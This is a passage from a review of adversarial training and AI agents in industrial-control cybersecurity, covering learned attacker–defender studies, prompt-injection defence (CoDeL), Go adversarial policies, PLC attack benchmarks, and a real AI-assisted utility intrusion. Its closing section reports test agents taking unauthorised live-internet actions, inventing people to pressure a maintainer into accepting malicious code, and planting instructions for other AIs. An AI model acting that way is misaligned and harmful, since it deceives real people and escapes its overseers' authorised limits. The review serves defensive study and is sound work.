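Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge the objection that the defender was bound to get better at detecting this attacker's attacks because it had trained on them. They reply that they aimed to test a process that keeps adapting rather than to build a detector for a fixed list of attacks. They add that finding the two-stage attack was a real discovery because nobody had programmed it into the system.

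The first half of the reply claims that the process can adapt to any intelligent adversary, but the experiments do not test this. Testing it would mean freezing the finished defender, training a new attacker against it from scratch, and reporting how much damage that attacker could do undetected. Malikussaid and Sutiyo report no such test, and they concede that their main results show the model detecting attacks it was trained on. The second half of the reply is fair, because a search that finds an unknown weakness in a detector is useful whatever the detector later scores.

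Attacker–defender training gave the defender both attack data and an opponent that adapted, and either could explain its gain over the ensemble trained without an attacker. That ensemble had trained on normal data and ordinary faults, so it had seen none of the attacker's attacks. Separating the two explanations would require a further comparison, with the same ensemble trained once on an equal number of attacks from an attacker that never changes.

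The replay result is more informative because ARC's attacker can only change actuator settings and cannot replay sensor readings. Replay is therefore the closest the study comes to testing an attack from outside the attacker–defender training. F1 on replay attacks rose by 0.20, almost as much as on the attacker's own attacks. This is some evidence that the training helps against other kinds of attack, although the paper does not explain how the replay attacks were made or whether the defender's training data included any. The paper also reports no results for SWaT, although it claims to have validated ARC there.

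### ROAM: hiding which sensor is which

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) let the attacker move last. Their system protects power grids with a moving-target defence, which keeps changing the configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

The false-data attack on a grid works because each false amount fits a particular meter. ROAM shuffles the sensors' identity labels before the readings travel to the control centre, so an attacker who alters the readings on the way adds many of the false amounts to the wrong sensors. The amounts no longer agree with one another, so the ordinary residual test can detect them.

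The control centre has to undo the shuffle. It can do so in under two milliseconds with a secret number, called a seed, that it shares with the device sending the data. Without the seed, it predicts the readings and matches each arriving value to the closest prediction, which takes about 90 milliseconds. A learned defender decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how many of them to recover by each method.

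The contest had four phases:

1. Haider and colleagues loaded two defenders that had already trained on 1,000 prepared attacks. The two used different learning algorithms, DQN and PPO.
2. They froze the DQN defender and trained an attacker against it.
3. They froze the attacker and trained both defenders further against it.
4. They froze the updated DQN defender and retrained the attacker against it.

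The next table compares prepared attacks with the final learned attacker. "Stealthy" is the share of false readings that reach the intended sensor and escape detection. "Error" is the relative error in the recovered readings at the attacked sensors.

| Grid and defender | Stealthy, prepared | Stealthy, learned | Error, prepared | Error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, DQN | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
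| 14 nodes, PPO | 4.9% | 4.3% | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| 57 nodes, DQN | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 57 nodes, PPO | 3.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
| 118 nodes, DQN | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |
| 118 nodes, PPO | 1.1% | 1.2% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

The defenders held up well when measured by stealthy attacks, but the error rose in all six cases. The rise for PPO on the largest grid is well within the variation between runs, but the error for DQN on that grid quadrupled, more than the 2.6-fold maximum the paper states. The attacker's reward gave more weight to damage than to avoiding detection, and the attacker seems to have found attacks that do harm even when the control centre notices them, since knowing that a reading is false does not give the operator the true one.

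The low stealth figures may also be partly due to a weak attacker. The prepared attacks were built to pass the residual test, but the learned attacker was not designed to keep its false amounts consistent with one another. The learned attacker was less stealthy than the prepared attacks in four of the six cases. The defenders' extra training could also explain this, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

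Haider and colleagues conclude that PPO recovers the readings more robustly under attack. But they retrained the attacker only against DQN, so they never tested PPO against an attacker tailored to it.

The attacker in training could not steal the seed, though a real intruder might. In a separate test on the 14-node grid, with a stolen seed and recovery by seed alone, 46.2% of false readings were stealthy when 20% of the sensors were shuffled, compared with 30.6% when none were, so shuffling made things worse. Yet the DQN defender learned to recover about 88% of its shuffled sensors on that grid by seed, because its reward favoured the faster method and it never faced a stolen seed in training. Haider and colleagues leave a test of the combined system with a stolen seed to future work.

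### Giving the attacker new actions

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied what happens when an attacker gains an ability that the defender never trained against. They used a simulated enterprise network rather than a plant, though the attacker's goal is to disrupt a critical operational server.

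The original scenario has two attackers with fixed strategies. Potteiger and colleagues added two attacker actions. One floods a machine with traffic, and the other is a stealthier way of breaking in, which the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Nobody knew the best way to use these actions, so the researchers first had to train an attacker. They rewarded it for each step towards the server, then trained an existing defender, KEEP, against it.

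Attacker success in the table is the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server. The defender's reward is a sum of penalties, so a figure closer to zero is better.

| Attacker's actions | Success before | Success after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| With flooding | 43% | 0% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| With stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
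| With both | 63% | 0% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

KEEP had been safe against the original attackers and could barely defend against the new actions, but it adapted well with training. It also kept most of its earlier skill. The researchers included the two fixed attackers in the new training, and neither disrupted the server afterwards. The defender's reward against them fell only slightly, for instance from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 against the more direct one.

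The "after" figures are circular in the same way as ARC's, because they measure performance against the attacker that KEEP had just trained against. Potteiger and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the adapted defender.

They also tested a defender that had won a public competition based on the original scenario. Neither fixed attacker ever disrupted the server. An attacker trained with the scenario's own reward disrupted it in 3% of time steps, and one trained with the staged reward did so in 66%, with the same actions available. The defender was already weak, but a poor search for attacks would have made it look safe.

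*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 25 experts from universities, industry and government. The experts advise against relying on fixed attackers except to find bugs early on. After that, they want training environments to include attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt, and they want both sides trained together where feasible. This advice is professional judgment, not an experimental result, but the competition winner's collapse is the kind of failure the experts warn about.

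### Moving and frozen opponents compared

A controlled comparison needs two defenders that differ only in whether the attacker they train against adapts. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison, though for prompt injection rather than physical plants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent will read, such as a web page or tool output, and the agent obeys them instead of its user.

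CoDeL's attacker searches over where to place an injection, what method to use and how to word it. It favours injections that succeed, especially those that leave the agent behaving normally for several steps before it goes wrong. After each round, the defender trains on the attacks that succeeded. It earns separate rewards for refusing the injection and for completing the user's task, so it cannot score well by abandoning every task.

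Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first at the end of training and then on a separate test set.

| Training | Training attacks, last round | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 0% | 9.7% |
| Attacker that adapts | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Training on fixed attacks removed most of the danger, and training against an adaptive attacker removed more than half of what was left. Ranking the two defenders by the middle column would put them in the wrong order, because the defender trained on fixed attacks looked perfect against those attacks but did worse than the other on the test set.

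With the defender frozen instead, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the attacker was able to improve. Part of the increase came from its preference for delayed attacks. When the researchers rewarded success alone, its success rate levelled off at about 51%.

Yang and colleagues then tested the finished defender against two outside collections of attacks, AutoDojo and ASPI, which adapt their injections to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, two to three times the rate on the ordinary test set but well below the 18.9% and 17.5% for the best competing defence. This is the nearest any of these studies of learned defenders comes to an independent test, and the result is encouraging. However, they did not run the defender trained on fixed attacks against the same two collections, so they have not shown that training against an adaptive opponent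 improved these results. They also tested only fairly small models of seven or eight billion parameters.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which OpenAI trained an attacker through self-play and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection and other attacks. Robustness improved when OpenAI jointly increased the attacker's search effort, the computation used for self-play and the range of training environments. Even this attacker had gaps, as it had trained less on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and on those that combine text with other media.

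### What happened in Go

Go is a much older and in some ways cleaner test of the same idea. The strongest Go programs learned by playing against themselves, so each had an opponent that improved as fast as it did. Idealised self-play ends at an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the program.

Game theorists measure the distance from that point by exploitability, which is how much a best response gains beyond the value of the game. In the two-sensor game, the value is 0.8, and a defender who always watches sensor A loses 1 unit to a best response, so the defender's exploitability is 0.2. Nobody can compute a best response in Go, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that exploitability is low.

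In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The first program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead.

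Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented the early pass and repeated the training. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and losing it. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. Both attackers lost to human amateurs, because they had found holes in KataGo's play without learning to play well themselves.

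*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three attempts at repair. KataGo's developer had been adding positions from the ring attack to its training since December 2022. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence, and it then won 92% of games. The developer added more positions in February 2024. Another retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

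Tseng and colleagues next tried attacker–defender training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the updated defender. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. They then trained a new attacker, which had never met the intermediate defenders, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final defender. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps per move. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

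The nine rounds are informative because they met most of the conditions for success. The rules of Go provided an exact simulator, the attacker could make any legal move, and the defender had not forgotten its earlier opponents. The search for attacks failed, however. Every attacker in the nine rounds used some version of the ring, and the defender learned to handle those versions without learning the general idea, which human players pick up easily. In three rounds the defender also looked stronger than it was, apparently because the attacker's training had got stuck.

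The training gave some protection. The new attacker did less well as the defender searched further ahead, and with deeper search the final defender was harder to exploit than the original KataGo. An intruder in a plant may also have a harder job than the attacker in Go, which could run the frozen program as often as needed, because this kind of training requires a copy of the defender or a good substitute. But both the Go results and the earlier adaptive tests of ensembles suggest that a defence that has beaten every known attack may still fall to one made specially for it.

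### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator of a plant is not as exact as the rules of Go, and its errors can mislead both the attacker and the defender. It can allow attacks that would not work on the real plant, so that the defender trains against threats that do not exist, or it can leave out effects that a real attack would exploit.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo try to reduce the first danger by combining physical equations with a correction learned from records of ordinary operation. They acknowledge that models learned from data can make physically impossible predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Attackers look for such inputs, so the twin may be least reliable in the states that matter most. Their experiment would not reveal this, because the Tennessee Eastman plant is itself a simulation. They also note that a different kind of plant would need new equations and new training for both attacker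 and defender.

Hicks and colleagues describe subtler errors in simulators. Some simulators give the defender what the workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a direct signal that a machine has been compromised, which no real monitoring tool could supply. Others make the attacker and defender take turns, although on a real network both act at once. A defender can learn to depend on these features and then behave unpredictably without them. Hicks and colleagues suggest checking the simulator against real software and hardware, or against data from the real system, before trusting anything trained on it.

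Haider and colleagues moved ROAM's DQN defender, without retraining, to a real-time hardware simulator of the 118-node grid, with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones. By the end of the session it had detected 83.2% of the attack, compared with about 93% in the original simulation. The more realistic equipment could explain the drop, but so could the attack, since the session used a single coordinated one. The grid was still simulated, so the test covers the communications better than the physics.

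### A trained attacker is also a store of attacks

Training a defender against a learned attacker leaves behind three things that would be useful to an intruder: a program that finds attacks on the particular system, a collection of attacks that worked, and a simulator for practising them.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo call this a dual-use dilemma and propose strict controls. The attacker would run only in a simulator with no possible connection to a working plant. A tamper-proof log would record everything the attacker did, and a review board could stop the work. They also want built-in limits that prevent the attacker from targeting the plant's safety systems or causing outcomes such as a toxic release.

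The paper does not discuss how those built-in limits weaken the training. If the attacker can never try the worst attacks, it covers a narrower range than a real attacker would, and the defender never trains against the attacks left out. Deleting the attacks after each round would also weaken the defender, because the stored attacks keep it from forgetting what it has learned. An operator who wants the full benefit of the training probably has to keep dangerous material and protect it as carefully as the plant itself.

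A leak could also affect other sites. The ring attack on KataGo worked unchanged against other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand. Attacks found on one plant's twin might similarly work on other plants with the same equipment and control logic.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from building an independent test attacker, because they have no defence to test. Haider and colleagues have published their trained defenders and all 1,500 prepared attacks. This seems sensible for standard test grids, since other researchers can look for weaknesses that the original attacker missed. Publishing such files for a working grid would give an intruder a copy of the defence to train against, so an independent test there would have to take place under the operator's control.

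## Language-model agents as attackers and defenders of industrial systems

The learned attackers in the last two sections needed a simulator to practise on. A language-model agent, a large language model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a task, can work without one. It has already learned from a large amount of text about networks, controllers and past attacks, and it can use the same tools as a human engineer. An intruder could therefore use an agent against a plant that nobody has simulated, and an operator could use one as the independent test attacker that most studies of attacker–defender training lacked.

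### How an agent attacks without training on the plant

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning chooses from a fixed list of actions and improves over thousands of attempts. A language-model agent starts from a written goal. At each turn, the model reads the history of the run and proposes one action, such as running a command or a short program it has just written. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the agent stops or uses up its budget. The model's parameters don't change during the run, so everything it learns about the plant is in that history.

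This makes the agent quick to start and flexible when a method fails, but nothing in its design pushes it towards the most damaging attack. A reinforcement learner that searches for a best response to one defender may find an attack nobody had thought of, like ARC's two-stage attack, while a language-model agent is more likely to try attacks people have already written about.

### The AI Security Institute's industrial range

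The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The other, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

In March 2026, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the industrial range, the newest models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and no run completed more than three.

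Scores on both ranges depend on how much computation the agent may use. AISI found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can buy a larger budget without any extra skill, so a low score at one budget is not a limit on what the model can do.

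In April, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, in three of ten attempts, but it failed on Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary information technology (IT) sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

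AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This appears to be the latest published result on that range. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (three successes are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%), but the best run only two months earlier had stopped after three steps.

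Models' general progress in hacking may be enough to explain the change, since ordinary IT had been the obstacle. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

Neither range had active defenders, and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alarm. The results therefore apply to weakly defended networks.

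### PLCBench: from a network connection to a physical effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) skipped the corporate network and gave each agent a direct network connection to a PLC. The study connected four commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to each of four simulated processes in turn: a single tank, a heater, a process in which level and temperature affect each other, and a group of four linked tanks. Five models attempted each of the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions.

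The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and live readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. Before the tests, the researchers checked that each process stayed safe for an hour if left alone. They also checked that a prepared script could reach the harmful goal, so no run failed because the task was impossible.

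Agents can be wrong about what they have achieved, so Zhou and colleagues scored them from independent records of the network, the controller and the process. They divided each attack into six stages:

| Stage | What it requires | Runs that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | The agent finds the controller's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Read | The controller returns valid data | 142 | 49 |
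| Write | The controller accepts a changed value | 141 | 1 |
| Manipulate | The changed value is one that helps control the process | 137 | 4 |
| Disrupt | The process stays in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Impact | The full harmful goal holds for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

The agent produced a sustained physical effect in 31.3% of runs. Of the other runs, 98 failed before the agent could read any data, 62 failed after it had changed a relevant value, and five failed in between. In these laboratory set-ups, an agent that could read from the controller could nearly always interfere with the process too.

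Of the 98 early failures, 96 happened on two controllers, the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi. All 60 runs on the Beckhoff found the service, but only 12 obtained data from it. On the Mitsubishi, only 12 runs found the service. In a separate test with simulated controllers that all used one common protocol, all 60 runs reached the "manipulate" stage. An unusual interface can slow an agent down, but Zhou and colleagues rightly advise against relying on one for security.

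The later failures depended more on the process. Once agents had changed a relevant value, they held the single tank at a harmful level in 25 of 34 runs. They succeeded in only 11 of 33 runs with the four linked tanks, where they had to keep one level high and another within a narrow band. The controllers' built-in protection helped less than it might have because it responded only after conditions had passed the harmful threshold. In the single tank, the harmful range started at 85% full, but emergency recovery started at 90%.

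More detailed readings of the process also helped the agents. In 90 runs with these readings, 64% of the agents that had changed a relevant value went on to produce a sustained effect, compared with 44% in 90 matching runs with the normal readings. This gives operators a reason to separate access to detailed monitoring data from permission to change settings.

### One model did most of the damage

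The overall figure of 31.3% hides large differences between models:

| Model | Sustained effect, of 48 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |

Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures came before it could read any data. Once it had changed a relevant value, it succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. The physical process was thus mainly an obstacle for weaker models. By July, AISI was already testing a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

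The low scores may partly reflect refusals, which Zhou and colleagues count as failed runs. GPT-5.5 produced a sustained effect in at least one of three attempts for all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts for only nine.

The harm in these tests was that a simulated process was in a bad state for half a minute. No equipment broke, no operator intervened and no detector was running. Some of the agents would have been easy to notice. Of the 48 runs that found the Beckhoff's service but never read from it, 40 used up all 100 actions. Zhou and colleagues recommend watching for failed connection attempts of this sort. A simple range check like MinMax would probably also have flagged a tank held above its normal level. But the agents were not told to stay hidden, so the tests give little indication of how easy it would be to detect agents that were.

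### Why the tests do not form a single trend

GPT-5.5 failed to complete Cooling Tower in the spring but produced a physical effect in 79% of its PLCBench runs. The starting point probably explains most of the difference, since PLCBench removed the IT steps where GPT-5.5 had got stuck. Model progress can't explain it, because both results come from the same model.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests that the consulting firm Booz Allen published in October 2026. In an isolated industrial laboratory, AI agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They worked with unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They started from a compromised network perimeter and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

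The 16-minute result is more interesting because it covers crossing from an ordinary network into an industrial one, where earlier agents had struggled. It suggests progress, unless the laboratory's network was easier to cross than AISI's. The finding that every objective was met is harder to interpret. If one success was enough to meet an objective, PLCBench's agents had already done as well in August, when they succeeded at least once in every combination but failed in more than two thirds of their runs.

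The security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to assemble complete attack plans from information about industrial targets, without carrying them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also regarded as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. A month earlier, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs used by water utilities.

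| Test | Starting point | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, March | Access to a simulated network | Seven steps of an industrial attack | 1.2–1.4 steps on average for the newest models |
| Cooling Tower, May | The same | The same | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| PLCBench, August | Direct connection to a PLC | Harmful state held for 30 seconds | 75 of 240 runs |
| Booz Allen, October | Compromised perimeter in at least one scenario | Objectives in eight scenarios | All met |
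| Frenos, October | Information about the target | A complete plan, not carried out | 5.2% to about 90%, depending on the model |

Only the two Cooling Tower rows measure progress on the same task. They show a rapid rise, and the Booz Allen tests are consistent with it, but the table as a whole does not give a rate of improvement.

### Two models in one intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

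According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude communicated with the attacker, planned the intrusion, and wrote and ran the attack tools, improving them as results came in. The GPT models processed the stolen data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. The models did different jobs instead of judging the same cases, so they formed neither an ensemble nor a cascade of the kinds described earlier. Neither company's models handled the whole operation, which may have made the misuse harder for either company to recognise.

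The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After the utility's office network was compromised in January, the attacker asked Claude to explore it, and Claude found a server that linked this network to the industrial systems. Claude recognised what the server was for without being told, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It then tried to guess the password with a large automated attack, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

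A password on a single login page stopped the attack at the boundary between office and industrial networks, close to where AISI's agents had got stuck. This is weak reassurance, since a default or reused password might have let the attacker through. Dragos also stresses that the techniques were familiar. But the tools took hours to develop instead of days or weeks, and the attacker needed less expertise because Claude supplied the industrial knowledge that the attacker seems to have lacked.

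In August 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were scouting Siemens S7 controllers in the United States and developing ways to attack them, using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. According to NSA (2026), the targets included manufacturing, energy, water treatment and chemical plants.

### Rehearsing attacks for the defence

The same abilities can help a defender find weaknesses before an attacker does. In adversary emulation, a security team reproduces the methods of a particular attacker to see which ones its defences detect. It can then fix any gaps and rerun the attack to check the fixes. Skilled people need a long time to reconstruct a complicated attack, so few operators can repeat the exercise often.

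Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks more quickly on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They built software that lets Claude turn a plain-language request into a chain of attack steps, and gave it some ready-made tools. When one of the tools failed, Claude found another known way past the same security feature.

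PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means three working weeks of 40 hours, that is 40 times faster. The estimate presumably leaves out the time spent building the software and tools. It also covers only the attack, and the operator still has to fix the weaknesses it reveals. But the work dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much weaker than current models.

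An agent of this kind could also test a detector that has trained against a learned attacker, since the agent and the detector have not adapted to each other. This advantage would shrink if the operator repeatedly repaired the defences against one model's typical attacks, so it would be sensible to reserve a different model for the final test. To represent an adaptive attacker, the agent would also need to know when the detector raises an alarm and have avoiding alarms as a goal.

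### Agents as defenders

A defending agent would fit well at the end of a cascade, investigating alarms from detectors that need less computation. The detector in the first section raised about 86 false alarms a day. An agent that spent five minutes on each would need about seven hours a day, and it would not suffer from alarm fatigue. It could compare the readings with maintenance records, check who had logged in and write a short explanation for the operator.

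The tank also takes five minutes to overflow, so the plant would still need a faster safeguard, such as the float switch. The agent would share the weaknesses of other cascades, including vulnerability to attacks that manipulate which cases reach it.

No published test appears to pit attacking agents against defending agents on an industrial range. Zhou and colleagues leave evaluating defences to later work. AISI plans ranges where the attacker would face active monitoring and real-time incident response.

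PLCBench offers some hints about how such a contest might go. In the runs that reached each stage, the process had spent five seconds in a warning state after a median of 26 actions, and the full harmful goal had held for 30 seconds after a median of 42. Forty of the 115 runs that disturbed the process never achieved the full goal. A defender might therefore have time to act between the first disturbance and the full goal, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long that interval was. The defender would also have the detailed process data that improved the attackers' results, and the control program, which the attackers lacked.

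The scoring would also have to penalise lost production and false interventions, or a defender could win by shutting down the plant at the first odd reading.

### When a test attacker acts outside the test

An agent that finds unexpected ways to reach a goal may act outside the test environment. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across two ranges and seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

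Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

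The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Some of the conditions encouraged them to look elsewhere for a solution. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters so that it could measure the models' full ability. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated networks, but had no explicit rules for using the internet.

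The bad instructions do not fully explain why the agents behaved this way, since some did so even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI describes the evidence on when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people as mixed.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure reliably estimates how often such behaviour would occur, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and files online that later agents found and used, and most of the unauthorised actions belonged to one sustained effort.

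The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and stopped the tests within about an hour. Three days would be far too long if an agent could reach working pumps or valves, since even the longest run in PLCBench lasted only an hour.

One agent also planted instructions that it expected other AI systems to read and follow. A defending agent in a plant would be exposed to the same trick, because it has to read logs and messages that an intruder may have written. CoDeL's training against prompt injection reduced this danger but did not remove it, so a defending agent should not be able to override a safety limit because of something it has read.

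AISI is now restricting internet access in its ranges, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. Industrial tests seldom need the internet, so they can usually be cut off from it entirely. Zhou and colleagues kept their controllers on an isolated network with no path to the internet or to any working plant. An operator testing a real control network cannot isolate it so completely, but can run the agent against a copy first and have a person approve each step that would change the plant.
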